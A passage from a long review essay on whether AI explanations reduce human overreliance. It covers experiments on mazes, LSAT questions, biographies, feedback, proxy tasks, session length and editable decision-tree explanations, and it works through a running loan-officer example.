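A different difficulty is that *V* includes pride and enjoyment, which are much harder to measure than a bonus. In the first study, participants received a flat $4 for about 20 minutes, with no bonus for right answers. If only money mattered, *V* would be zero and nobody would have checked anything. Highlighted paths still reduced overreliance, so participants must have cared about being right for other reasons, and a few said they enjoyed the mazes.

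In the fifth study, 76 people chose repeatedly between earning 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion and earning fewer credits for solving it with an explanation as well. The payment for the option with an explanation fell each time they chose it and rose each time they refused it, until it settled near the point where they had no preference between the two options. People gave up about 17 more credits for an explanation in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions. They were willing to give up more for explanations that saved more work, as the account predicts.

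The main limit of all five studies is the kind of explanation they used. A highlighted path is close to a proof, because a path that reaches the exit without crossing a wall shows that the answer is right. A feature attribution can tell Jonas that the missed repayments added 11 points to Maria's estimated risk, but he still can't tell from it whether she will default. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that SHAP explanations give only a rough understanding of a model and don't necessarily reveal whether its answer is correct.

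*In Search of Verifiability* (2023), by Fok and Weld, generalizes this limit, arguing that explanations improve reliance only when they let people verify the AI's answer. In the inequality, an explanation that can't expose errors has a *d* of zero, so even a quick check isn't worthwhile. If this is right, making heatmaps easier to read would do little to improve decisions unless they also gave people something to check.

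### Visual puzzles and law questions

The best current test of task dependence comes from Cohen and colleagues, who measured agreement and error recovery on two very different tasks. On visual puzzles, where students had to find the missing panel in a grid of shapes, explanations revealed after the AI's answer made them more confident but no more accurate. On the LSAT, however, a language model's written rationales were associated with a gain of 24 points over the AI's answer alone.

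The staged procedure does not explain the null result on the puzzles, which also appeared in a separate experiment where 100 other students saw everything at once. Those who worked alone got 24.6% right, and the four groups with AI support got between 53.5% and 60.5%. The scores of these four groups did not differ significantly, whether students saw only the AI's answer or also a heatmap, a written rationale, or the probability the AI gave to each option.

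The AI was right in six of the ten cases in both this puzzle experiment and the LSAT one, so accepting every answer would have scored 60%. With written rationales on the LSAT, students corrected 47.5% of the AI's wrong answers, which added 19 points to that score, and rejected 10.8% of its right answers, which took away 6.5. With written rationales on the puzzles, they gained 6.5 points and lost 9.5, so their accuracy was 57.0%, lower than if they had accepted every answer.

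| Task and support | Agreement with correct advice | Error recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, language-model rationale | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles, probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT, AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT, language-model rationale | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT, expert-written rationale | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT, probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

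The pay was the same on both tasks, so it can't explain the contrast. Cohen and colleagues suggest that format may explain it. Readers of a rationale about a visual puzzle have to translate words back into shapes, whereas an LSAT question and its rationale are both in words.

Two of their results count against this explanation. Heatmaps are visual, like the puzzles, but they gave no clear gain over the answer alone. The expert-written rationales on the LSAT were also in ordinary language, but students who read them scored 17 points lower than students who read the language model's. Matching the format may be necessary, but it clearly wasn't sufficient. Students also rated the language model's rationales clearer than the experts' (4.40 against 3.70 out of 5), so the quality of the writing may have mattered as much as its format.

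Each condition had only 20 students. Each student saw four wrong answers from the AI, so the LSAT recovery rates of 47.5% and 27.5% correspond to 38 and 22 corrections out of 80. The students came from science and engineering courses, and the researchers required sufficient English but did not test it. Some students may have valued the rationales partly because they helped with a difficult English text.

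More seriously, the AI changed along with the task. ChatGPT-5 wrote the LSAT rationales. The puzzle rationales came from an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had trouble counting the shapes in some puzzles, so the researchers added the counts to its instructions. The heatmaps and probabilities on the puzzles came from DCNet, a network trained on puzzles of this kind. A stronger model might have written rationales that helped with the puzzles too. The difference between the tasks is large, but it combines differences in task, model and explanation, and Cohen and colleagues say that their experiments can't isolate the contribution of any one of these factors.

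### Familiar subjects and close calls

An earlier study, *Are Explanations Helpful?* (Wang and Yin, 2021), tested the same explanation methods on two tasks. It had 782 people predict whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and 561 people predict whether spruce or fir was the main tree in an area of forest. In a pilot study, 83% of participants said they knew more about the first subject. In the main study, each person judged 32 cases, answering before and after seeing the AI's prediction.

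One group saw no explanation. The others saw the overall importance of each feature to the model, the contribution of each feature to the case at hand, similar past cases, or counterfactual explanations. Feature contributions led to more appropriate reliance on the model in the reoffending task but not in the forest task. A longer paper from 2022, *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, added a further experiment and found that when people knew little about the subject, many explanations did not help them understand the model, recognize when it was unsure, or match their trust to its reliability.

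This is better evidence for task dependence than a comparison between unrelated experiments. But the two tasks differ in more than familiarity. Familiarity was also self-reported, and most people have opinions about crime whether or not they can predict it.

Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, varied difficulty within a single task. Their 200 participants read short biographies and chose each person's profession from five options, with help from an AI that was right 74% of the time. About half also saw a LIME feature attribution, which highlighted the words that counted most for and against the AI's answer.

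The researchers measured a biography's difficulty by how much participants disagreed when they classified it without AI. If *m* is the share who chose the most common answer, the difficulty score is 1 − (*m* − 0.2)/0.8. The score is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when answers are spread evenly over the five professions. If 60% chose the most common answer, the score is 0.5. The 14 biographies that the AI got wrong had scores from 0.1 to 0.66.

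Highlights reduced agreement with wrong advice on the easy biographies. The benefit shrank as difficulty rose, and on the hardest biographies people with highlights followed wrong advice slightly more often than people without them. This change in the effect was only just significant (p = 0.039), and the corresponding result for accuracy was not significant (p = 0.118). Even on easy biographies, people did worse with the AI's wrong advice than with no AI, whether or not they saw highlights.

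This is consistent with the maze experiments, where explanations helped with the hardest cases, because the two tasks are difficult in different ways. A large maze takes a long time to solve, but it has one answer that anyone can confirm. A biography is hard when it suits two professions about equally well, even though it takes no longer to read than an easy one. Highlighting the word "patients" doesn't show whether the person is a physician or a surgeon. Zhang and colleagues argue that people who are unsure of the answer have nothing to check the AI against, which fits Fok and Weld's claim about verification.

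If so, explanations help most with decisions that take a lot of work to make but are easy to check, and least with close calls. That would be unfortunate for Jonas, who can decide clear cases without help and mainly wants support with applicants like Maria.

An explanation may not help people even when it contains the information they need. In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) asked people with some experience of machine learning to decide which of two models was more likely to classify an image correctly. Both models were meant to detect trains and buses, but one had been trained on mislabelled images and detected cars instead. The researchers tested two common heatmap methods and an artificial "oracle" heatmap, designed so that the difference between the two models' highlighting always revealed the right answer.

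People without heatmaps chose correctly 67.8% of the time, and people who saw the oracle heatmaps throughout did so 75.6% of the time, a difference that could easily be chance. The experiment's other results were noisy too. With a heatmap method called SmoothGrad, accuracy was 80.0% when people saw the heatmaps only while learning about the models, but 48.9% when they saw them throughout. The study had only 43 participants across seven settings, or about six in each, so even a sizeable benefit could have gone undetected. Participants also read the oracle heatmaps in widely different ways, although simple rules had produced them, and the heatmaps could help only people who worked out how they encoded the answer.

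Some evidence counts against task dependence. Vered, Livni and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of explanations on automation bias*, tested several forms of explanation in a board-game-like task called Coloured Trails and in a simulated radiology task. Explanations did not reduce errors from over-reliance on the system in either task, and sometimes increased them, although people finished faster. The two tasks have little in common, so getting the same result in both fits the view that explanations add little.

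### Carrying an explanation over to the next task

All these experiments treat people as new to each task. But someone who has learned how one AI system works may assume that the next one works the same way. Wang, Zhang and Lim (2026), in *Transferable XAI*, studied this with pairs of related models, such as one that predicted diabetes risk and another that predicted heart disease risk. The explanations listed a weight for each factor. To predict a patient's risk, one multiplies each weight by how far the patient is from average on that factor and adds the results to the average risk.

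The researchers first asked 16 students to think aloud as they tried to predict the models' outputs. Students who had an explanation for only one disease understood that disease's model well but tended to apply its weights to the other disease too. One student described multiplying the patient's figures by the factors learned for the first disease.

The weights for the two diseases could be very different. Age counted 1.6 times as much for heart disease as for diabetes. Average blood sugar counted about a fifth as much for heart disease as for diabetes, and in the opposite direction. This describes the model and doesn't mean that high blood sugar protects the heart. Suppose an extra percentage point of blood sugar adds 10 points to the predicted risk of diabetes. It would then subtract about 2 points from the predicted risk of heart disease, and a student who reused the diabetes weight for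 heart disease would be wrong by 12 points.

Wang and colleagues' remedy was to show how each weight changes from one task to the next. If *w* is a factor's weight in the first task, its weight in the second is *κ*·*w*. The method keeps as many values of *κ* as possible at 1, so that people have only a few changes to remember. In an experiment with 400 online participants, people who saw these changes predicted the second model's outputs more accurately than people who saw no explanation for it or saw either model's weights alone. However, some students in the earlier study had preferred separate explanations because they were simpler.

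The evidence for the mistake is thin, since only some of the 16 students lacked an explanation for the second task. Predicting a model's output is also a proxy task, and a person who does it badly may still make good medical decisions. But the cost-benefit account predicts the mistake, because reusing an old explanation takes almost no effort. If Jonas moves from personal loans to mortgages, he may keep treating a short time in the job as a serious warning even though the mortgage model gives it hardly any weight. The effect of an explanation may therefore depend on a person's previous tasks as well as the current one, which an experiment with a single task can't detect.

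### Measuring fit in advance

The main objection to this view is that "it depends on the fit" predicts very little unless someone measures the fit beforehand. The studies show how easily researchers can account for a result after seeing it. When highlighted paths made no clear difference in medium mazes, Vasconcelos and colleagues suggested that the mazes weren't hard enough. Zhang and colleagues had expected explanations to have no effect on easy decisions, but that is where they helped.

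The LSAT is a clearer example. Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations did not reduce overreliance on LSAT questions, and Vasconcelos and colleagues suggested that the logical explanations were too complicated to understand. Cohen and colleagues later obtained their largest gain with written rationales on LSAT questions. The two results may differ because the later rationales were clearer, but the cost-benefit account gave no firm reason beforehand to expect so large a gain.

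A taxonomy of tasks could answer the objection if it let researchers predict from a new task's category whether an explanation would help. *A Missing Piece in the Puzzle* (Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju, 2023) adapts a taxonomy that the organisational researcher Robert Wood developed for work tasks in general. The adapted version scores tasks on three kinds of complexity. Component complexity is the number of separate pieces of information a task requires, coordinative complexity is the number of steps, and dynamic complexity is how much either changes over time.

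Salimzadeh and colleagues applied these scores to 127 papers from 2019 to 2022 and found that most tasks had low or medium component complexity. Few researchers had considered complexity when designing their experiments, and some had picked a task simply because data were plentiful or earlier studies had used it. The literature therefore seldom covers tasks like that of a nurse who combines dozens of changing measurements.

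These scores would separate a small maze from a large one, which takes more steps, but not Zhang and colleagues' easy biographies from the hard ones, because both require a person to read a short text and choose one of five professions. Wood's approach defines complexity independently of anyone's ability, so the scores also leave out what the person knows, including the familiarity that seemed to matter in Wang and Yin's experiment. Salimzadeh and colleagues add that features such as stakes are hard to fit into their scheme.

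In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) classify studies by what people analyse, why they analyse it and who they are. They ask researchers to report participants' knowledge of the subject, of data analysis and of AI. They blame many of the field's contradictions on poor descriptions of tasks and too little testing with the intended users. Only 12 of the 41 papers in their table tested a system with the domain experts it was meant for.

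Neither taxonomy resolves the objection yet. Both sort existing experiments, which helps readers find studies similar to their own case but doesn't test whether the categories predict new results. Both describe only the task or the people, while fit also depends on the particular explanation. The highlighted path and the written directions were used with the same maze and the same kind of participant, but only one reduced overreliance.

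Direct measurement looks more promising. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) proposes a pilot study in which people do the task without explanations, so that designers can choose explanations that supply what those people lack. Its reanalysis of earlier experiments found that spotting deceptive texts and judging the sentiment of texts differed substantially in how much explanations could improve on people's unaided performance. For example, if people already make the right decision in 95% of cases, no explanation can raise their accuracy by more than 5 percentage points.

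A pilot of this kind can show the maximum benefit, but not how close people will come to it, as Im and colleagues' oracle heatmaps suggest. Researchers would also need to measure how long people take to check an explanation and to solve the task alone, count how often a check exposes an error, and record their prediction before the main experiment. Vasconcelos and colleagues came closest to this by first trying out their mazes on six people and registering most of their predictions in advance. But they used a task in which they could set the difficulty by changing the size of the grid, and in which every wrong explanation contains a visible mistake.

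## The view that the experiments themselves make people passive

A third view is that experiments often don't show how people would use the same explanations outside them. Supporters of the first two views mostly assume that they do. A participant who has never used the system before, judges thirty cases in one sitting and never learns which answers were right has little chance to find out what the explanations are good for. A loan officer who had worked with the same model for a year might use them quite differently. If so, some of the passive viewing in the literature would result from how researchers set up their studies.

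### Synergy with and without feedback

Berger and colleagues make this case about feedback. They re-analysed the 74 studies in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis and recorded, for each result, how many cases participants judged, whether they could practise, and whether they learned the right answer after each decision (outcome feedback). The typical study had one session, a median of 30 cases, no practice and no feedback. Still, 155 of the 370 effect sizes came from conditions that offered practice, while only 98 came from conditions with feedback.

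The outcome they looked at was synergy, the amount by which people and AI together do better than whichever of the two does better alone:

synergy = (accuracy together − accuracy of the better one alone) / standard deviation

Suppose Jonas alone gets 70% of loan decisions right, the model alone gets 80%, and the two together get 76%. With a standard deviation of 14 points, the synergy is (76 − 80)/14, or −0.29. Jonas gained six points from the model, but the bank would have done better by accepting every recommendation.

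Berger and colleagues estimated a synergy of −0.31 (95% interval −0.48 to −0.11) in studies that gave explanations without feedback. The estimate was 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) in studies that gave both. The results were about 21 times as likely if feedback made a difference in these studies as if it made none (a Bayes factor of 21). They found no evidence that feedback mattered in studies without explanations.

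Where the AI is more accurate than the person, someone who accepts every answer without looking at the explanation has a synergy of exactly zero. Synergy falls below zero only when people reject more right answers than they correct wrong ones. Negative synergy in those studies therefore comes from poor choices about which answers to override, so −0.31 should not be read as a measure of passivity. Feedback would have to improve those choices as well as get people to act.

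### How feedback could make an explanation useful

Suppose Jonas's model is right in 80% of cases. In a quarter of all cases, the feature attribution gives most weight to the applicant's short time in the job, and half of those recommendations are wrong. In the other three quarters, only 10% are wrong. Seeing most weight on short time in the job is therefore a useful warning, but the screen doesn't label it as one. Without feedback on which recommendations were wrong, Jonas might never discover it, however many attributions he read.

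After 40 cases with feedback, he would have seen about five errors in the ten cases with that pattern and three in the other thirty. He could then decide the cases with the pattern himself and follow the model on the rest. If he gets 70% of the cases he decides right, their combined accuracy is 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.85, five percentage points better than the model alone, so the synergy is positive. Feedback without explanations would teach him how often the model fails, and perhaps for which applicants, but not that errors are more common when its reasoning shows this pattern.

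The example depends on explanations looking different when the model is wrong, and on people seeing enough errors to notice the difference. An experiment may not meet these conditions.

The re-analysis can't show that feedback had this effect. None of the 74 studies randomly assigned whether people received feedback, so the studies with feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. For example, their AI systems may have been closer to people's own accuracy, and synergy depends heavily on whether the person or the AI does better alone. Only ten studies gave feedback, and only four of those included explanations. A large share of the results with feedback came from Bansal and colleagues' 2021 paper. The interval for synergy, from −0.18 to 0.48, also includes zero and slightly negative values.

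### Experiments that varied feedback

Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues did assign feedback at random in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021). In two experiments, 1,511 online participants estimated how likely couples who had met at a speed-dating event were to want a second date. For each of 12 couples, the first two for practice, participants made their own estimate and then revised it after seeing the prediction of an AI that was about 79% accurate. Some saw no explanation, some saw a SHAP chart of which factors mattered to the model overall, and some saw a LIME chart for that couple. Half of each group also learned after each revision whether the couple had matched.

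Feedback moved people's estimates further towards the AI's, by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. It reduced their errors by about 0.16 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.05 in the second, though the second reduction could be due to chance. Explanations did not clearly improve accuracy in either experiment. They also worked no better with feedback than without it, contrary to what Berger and colleagues' figures suggest.

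Feedback made people more active. The share of revisions that went past the AI's own estimate rose from 8.5% to 21.3%, and the share that moved away from it rose from 3.2% to 6.6%. Ahn and colleagues found that people tended to trust the AI less when judging the next couple if following it had just made their estimate worse. Reacting to the last result in this way can do harm when the AI is usually more accurate than they are.

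This is the most direct evidence against the view, but it tests only a short period of learning. With ten scored couples and an AI that is right about 79% of the time, a participant would typically see two clear errors. Jonas would need to see far more than that to connect errors with a pattern in the attributions. There is also no sign that the charts looked different when the AI was wrong. If they didn't, no amount of feedback could have made them useful as warnings.

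Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that feedback had a large effect when a language model argued for its answers. In their third experiment, 420 students answered questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then got advice on five of them. On the first four, the advice was always right for some students and always wrong for others. On the fifth, it was wrong for everyone and contradicted a correct answer the student felt very sure about. Half of the students discussed each question with the model, while the others saw only a line stating its answer. The researchers also randomly varied whether students learned the correct answer after each question. The table shows how many gave up their correct answer on the fifth question.

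| Advice and feedback | After four right answers | After four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Bare answer, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Bare answer, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Students who got feedback learned to discount an adviser that had always been wrong, while those who got none followed good and bad advisers about equally often. So an experiment without feedback can make people look more gullible than they would be after a few corrections.

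The students probably learned how far to trust the adviser, though, rather than how to recognise a bad argument. The effect of feedback was not clearly larger for conversations than for bare answers, which contained no argument to assess. Among students whose adviser had been right four times, 67% of those with feedback gave up a correct answer, compared with 38% of those without it. Feedback on a reliable system can therefore make people more likely to accept its rare mistakes. The students also had little chance to learn to tell good arguments from bad ones, because each adviser had been either always right or always wrong.

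One exploratory result also suggests that arguments can help people who get no feedback. When the model disagreed with these students during the first four questions, they switched to its answer in 81% of cases if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. There was no such difference when the model gave only an answer, without an argument. Jones and colleagues caution that they did not vary whether the advice was right separately from the adviser's record. Still, the result counts against the strongest reading of the re-analysis, that explanations help only people who get feedback.

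### What an ideal reasoner could have known

Many experiments also leave out information that participants need. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) proposes checking whether an ideal reasoner, who reads the screen perfectly and makes no mistakes of logic, could identify the best decision from what the researchers provided. If not, the experiment can't show that the participants were biased.

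The best decision is the one with the highest expected score given the available information, and it may still turn out badly. Someone who takes an umbrella because of a forecast of rain has not made a mistake if the day stays dry. To find the best decision, the reasoner must know the possible outcomes, the available choices and how the researchers will score each combination. They must also know enough about how the information on the screen relates to the outcomes to calculate, by Bayes' rule,

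P(outcome | information) = P(information and outcome) / P(information)

Hullman and colleagues illustrate this with an invented experiment on booking flights. An AI predicts delays with 80% accuracy, and participants lose 50 cents whenever they book a flight that runs late or pass up one that is on time. Nobody tells them how common delays are. Participants who see LIME explanations follow wrong advice more often than those who don't, and the imagined researchers conclude that explanations promote overreliance.

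The missing information is how common delays are, as a simplified example shows. Suppose the AI is right about 80% of late flights and 80% of punctual ones, and it predicts that a certain flight will be late. If half of all flights run late, the chance of a delay is 80%, and the best decision is not to book. If only one flight in ten runs late, the chance is (0.1 × 0.8)/(0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2), or 31%, and the best decision is to book despite the AI's advice. Even an ideal reasoner couldn't tell which decision was best without knowing how common delays were, so it would be unfair to call participants biased for choosing wrongly.

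Hullman and colleagues applied their test to 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. In 39 of them, decisions could be scored as better or worse, and all 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only ten gave participants enough information to identify the best decision in at least one condition, and only seven did so in every condition. Fourteen paid participants a flat fee, which left participants to guess how much accuracy mattered.

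As Hullman and colleagues acknowledge, a randomised experiment can still show that one group made more correct decisions than another, even if nobody had enough information to decide well. Their criticism therefore does not undermine Haag's average of 0.09. It does undermine the claim that people neglected explanations they should have used, unless the study told them how useful the explanations were. Before he gets any feedback, Jonas has no reason to think that a large weight on short employment is a warning, and neither would an ideal reasoner in his position, so skimming the attribution may be sensible.

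Participants may draw on their own knowledge of flights or loans, as people do at work. Hullman and colleagues argue that researchers are then also scoring how well participants' beliefs happen to match the chosen data. This adds noise to an experiment on how people use explanations.

### Guessing the AI's answer

The criticism of study design goes back at least to *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020), which objected to proxy tasks where people guess what the AI will answer. People have to study the AI's explanation to guess its answer, but they can ignore the explanation when they have a decision to make. Proxy tasks may therefore overstate how much people use explanations, while missing feedback may lead studies to understate it.

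Buçinca and colleagues ran one experiment of each kind, using the same 24 pictures of meals and a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. In the proxy experiment, 183 people saw how much fat each meal contained and guessed whether the AI would classify the fat content as above a certain percentage. In the other, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 18 had no help, 19 saw the AI's answer, and 65 saw its answer with an explanation. Everyone who got explanations saw both an example-based kind, which showed four meals the AI classed as similar, and a kind that listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised.

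| Measure | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: correct guesses | 64% | 64% |
| Proxy task: trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Real decision: trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Real decision: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Real decision: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

The proxy task did not predict the most important result, which was how often people recovered from the AI's errors. People guessed the AI's answers equally well with both kinds of explanation, but when they made the decision themselves, they recovered from its errors much more often if it showed similar meals than if it listed ingredients. In the proxy task, 62% said they would rather use the AI that showed similar meals, but among people who made real decisions, 63% preferred the one that listed ingredients, even though they were worse at catching errors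 with it.

Buçinca and colleagues suspect that mental effort explains the difference. People in the proxy task found the ingredient lists more demanding. People in the real task could avoid that effort by accepting the AI's answer, and may have taken the more complicated explanation as a sign of competence. When 11 other people did the real task while thinking aloud, eight preferred the similar meals, as most people in the proxy task had. Thinking aloud probably made them read the explanations more closely.

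In the real decisions, participants got 46% right alone, 68% with the AI's answer and 74% with an explanation as well, so the results don't show that explanations are useless once people are free to ignore them. But the six-point gain is uncertain. The groups without explanations were tiny, and the degrees of freedom show that the analysis treated each answer as independent, although every participant gave 24 of them. This makes chance differences look more reliable than they are. Participants would have got 75% right by accepting the AI's answer every time.

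The criticism applies to designers who choose an explanation because it did well in a proxy task and then find that people at work barely read it. Haag's average is unaffected because it excludes proxy tasks.

### Long sessions

Experiments could also make people passive by tiring them. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, noted that participants in well-known experiments had judged between 20 and 50 cases in a row, which few real jobs require. They asked 47 people to read 50 short biographies and choose each person's profession from five options, with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. About half the people saw LIME highlights. Some did all 50 biographies in one session, and others did ten sessions of five, at least an hour apart, through links sent to their phones.

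Each set of five contained exactly one wrong prediction, so the researchers could track overreliance over time. In most conditions it rose by about 1.5 percentage points per set, or 13 points between the first set and the last. People also spent less time on each biography as the study went on. In the single session, the average fell from about 24 seconds to about 10. This is consistent with people ceasing to check as a study goes on.

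Short sessions didn't reduce overreliance, although they should have if fatigue caused it. People who worked in ten short sessions followed wrong advice more often on average, though a separate analysis that compared individual participants found no clear difference. Overreliance fell slightly over time only among those who had short sessions and no highlights. With highlights, it rose in both formats. Zhang, Tong and colleagues treat these results with caution because each of the four conditions had only about a dozen people, and participants complained that ten sessions were a nuisance. The short sessions, which were meant to reduce fatigue, may have been tiring too. People may also come to trust an AI more as they use it, which would happen at work as well as in an experiment.

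The results also complicate the case for longer experiments. People need to see many cases to learn which explanations signal errors, but if their attention declines as fast as it did here, they may stop reading the explanations before they have seen enough errors to learn from.

### Jobs without feedback

Even if feedback does turn passive readers into skilled ones, experiments without it could still be a fair model of many jobs. Jones and colleagues point out that real feedback may come too late, have several possible causes, or never come at all. Jonas faces all three problems. A borrower may take years to default, and the cause may be an illness that no model could have predicted. If Jonas refuses Maria's loan, he will never find out whether she would have repaid it. His situation is closer to that of a participant who gets no feedback than to that of one who sees the right answer after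 every case.

The bank could, however, train him on old loans whose outcomes it already knows. So it matters whether people can learn to use explanations while they get feedback and still use them well after it ends.

An experiment could settle this by assigning explanations and immediate feedback independently at random and giving everyone a few hundred cases over several weeks. Participants would be told how common each outcome is and how each decision will be scored, so that the study passes Hullman and colleagues' test. Some would get explanations that differ between the AI's right and wrong answers, and others would get equally plausible explanations that don't. At the end, everyone would judge new cases without feedback, and the researchers would report agreement with correct advice separately from error recovery. Other groups could get delayed feedback, or one of the kinds that *Learning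 from an Unknown DGP* (2026) suggests comparing: feedback on the true answer, on the AI's accuracy, or on the participant's own first judgement together with the AI's advice. That paper's own experiment gave no feedback and found no overall learning from AI recommendations.

If feedback raised the benefit of explanations by 0.6 standard deviations, a study would need about 350 people in four equal groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. For an increase of 0.3, it would need about 1,400. Ahn and colleagues had enough people but too few cases.

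If study design makes people view explanations passively, people trained with both feedback and informative explanations should catch more of the AI's errors in the final cases than people trained with feedback alone, without rejecting more of its right answers. If the two groups did equally well after hundreds of cases, supporters of this view could no longer blame the lack of feedback, and the case that explanations add little would be much stronger.

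## Does acting on an explanation work better than reading it?

Training with feedback may remedy passive viewing, and so may giving people something to do with the explanation itself. If Jonas could rewrite the rule behind a refusal, he would have to decide whether he agreed with it, and if he didn't, his edit would change the bank's model. The doctors and teachers whom Mansi and colleagues interviewed seldom mentioned interactions with the AI, but most explainers don't let people edit anything.

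In *Editable XAI*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison so far between editing an explanation and reading one. They recruited 43 people aged 19 to 30 through a university mailing list and asked them to predict an AI's outputs. Fifteen could only read the AI's rules, 14 could rewrite them by hand, and 14 could rewrite them with CoExplain, a tool that also suggests changes.

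### From rules to a network and back

The rules form a decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no tests that ends in a prediction. Jonas might want to refuse anyone who missed at least two repayments last year and has been in their job for less than 24 months, and approve everyone else. That is a tree with two tests. The model underneath is a neural network, which people can't read directly. CoExplain connects the two in four steps:

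1. The system trains a tree to reproduce the network's outputs, a process called distillation. This tree is the explanation. In the study, the trees agreed with their networks in about 97% of cases.
2. The user changes thresholds, adds or removes tests, or draws a new tree.
3. The system converts the user's tree into a network. Each test becomes a pair of artificial neurons, one for yes and one for no, which store its threshold as a number.
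4. If the user asks for help, the system trains this network on known cases and distils a new tree from it. The new tree appears beside the user's own, and the user can accept all of it, parts of it or none.

The conversion works because arithmetic can express "and" and "or". The variable *p* is 1 if an applicant missed two repayments and 0 otherwise, and *q* is 1 if the applicant has been in the job for less than 24 months and 0 otherwise. The network combines the tests as max(0, *p* + *q* − 1). Maria has two missed repayments and fourteen months in her job, so the result is max(0, 1 + 1 − 1) = 1, which means refusal. With thirty months in the job, *q* would be 0, the result would be 0, and she would get the loan. When several paths lead to the same prediction, the network adds their results and caps the sum at 1. Near a threshold, the values change smoothly from 0 to 1, so training can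 move the threshold in small steps.

The system can adjust the rules in two ways. It can change only the thresholds, so that Jonas's 24 months might become 20 while the rest of his tree stays the same. Or it can change the structure too, for example by adding a test for card debt. Training then minimises

*L*(data) + *λ*₁·*L*(predictions) + *λ*₂·*L*(structure)

where *L*(data) penalises wrong answers on known cases, *L*(predictions) penalises disagreement with the user's tree, and *L*(structure) penalises insertions, deletions and other changes to that tree. The user sets *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ with two sliders. High values keep the result close to Jonas's own rules, and low values let the data decide.

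### What the editors gained

Participants worked on three tasks in which an AI classified incomes, house prices and heart disease risk as high or low. For each task, the researchers gave them guideline rules to stand in for what a user already knows. They had trained the original AI on different data so that its rules would conflict with the guideline. For example, the house price guideline came from data on one side of a 50-year age cutoff, and the AI was trained on data from the other side.

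Participants predicted the AI's output for 20 cases per task, once before and once after looking at its tree. They then saw the AI's output and the right answer. The table shows how often they predicted the output correctly.

| Task | Read only | Edit by hand | Edit with CoExplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, before seeing the tree | 66.6% | 80.6% | 81.4% |
| Income, after | 77.1% | 87.5% | 91.9% |
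| House price, before | 61.6% | 82.5% | 80.6% |
| House price, after | 61.9% | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Heart disease, before | 60.5% | 89.2% | 84.4% |
| Heart disease, after | 74.4% | 92.8% | 93.9% |

Both editing groups clearly outperformed the readers and did not differ significantly from each other. Chen and colleagues report the other results mainly as averages over the three tasks.

| Measure | Read only | Edit by hand | Edit with CoExplain |
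|---|---|---|---|
| Changes separating the AI's tree from the guideline | 13.7 | 3.1 | 6.6 |
| AI's accuracy on the guideline's kind of data | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
| AI's accuracy on the original AI's kind of data | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| Edits by the user | none | 14.1 | 9.0 |
| Rounds of editing | none | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| Minutes spent editing | none | 7.2 | 3.4 |

Editing brought the AI closer to what participants had learned, but hand editing lowered its accuracy by 19 points on the data used to build the original AI. CoExplain's suggestions recovered about half of that loss, in less than half the editing time. Jonas's edits improve the model if the guideline suits the bank's applicants better than the old data does, and damage it otherwise. The gain on data that fits the guideline is less certain than it looks, because the overall test for a difference between the three groups was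 not significant.

Rules can be an efficient way to change a model. In Chen and colleagues' simulation of the heart disease task, ordinary retraining needed labels for 148 of 460 cases to fit the guideline as well as CoExplain did. Labelling those cases would take about 16 minutes at 6.6 seconds each.

The results on understanding are harder to interpret, because the groups predicted the outputs of different models. Editors predicted those of a model built from rules they had just written, while readers predicted those of a model that the researchers had designed to clash with the guideline. One editor explained that "the judgment process was written by myself". If Jonas sets a limit of 24 months, he can predict what the model will do with Maria without learning anything about how the bank's original model works.

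The figures are consistent with this. Editors already had most of their lead over readers before they looked at the tree for the case in question. Looking at it raised readers' scores by 10.5 points on income and 13.9 on heart disease, at least as much as it raised either editing group's. Editors gained more than readers only on house prices, but they had less room to improve on all three tasks.

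Chen and colleagues say they randomly assigned participants to all three groups, but the hand-editing group appears to consist of the 14 people from their preparatory study, who thought aloud while they edited. If so, its members were not randomly assigned, and thinking aloud may have made them pay closer attention, as it probably did in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment.

Predicting an AI's output is also a proxy task. Participants never had to catch the AI's mistakes while making their own decisions, so the experiment didn't measure error recovery. They accepted about 90% of CoExplain's suggested changes, which could reflect good suggestions or deference. When the tool kept dropping age from the house price rules, one participant concluded, "maybe I should just follow the AI". Tools like this could lead people to over-rely on the AI's rules instead of its single answers, which would affect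 every later case.

### Reading something useful

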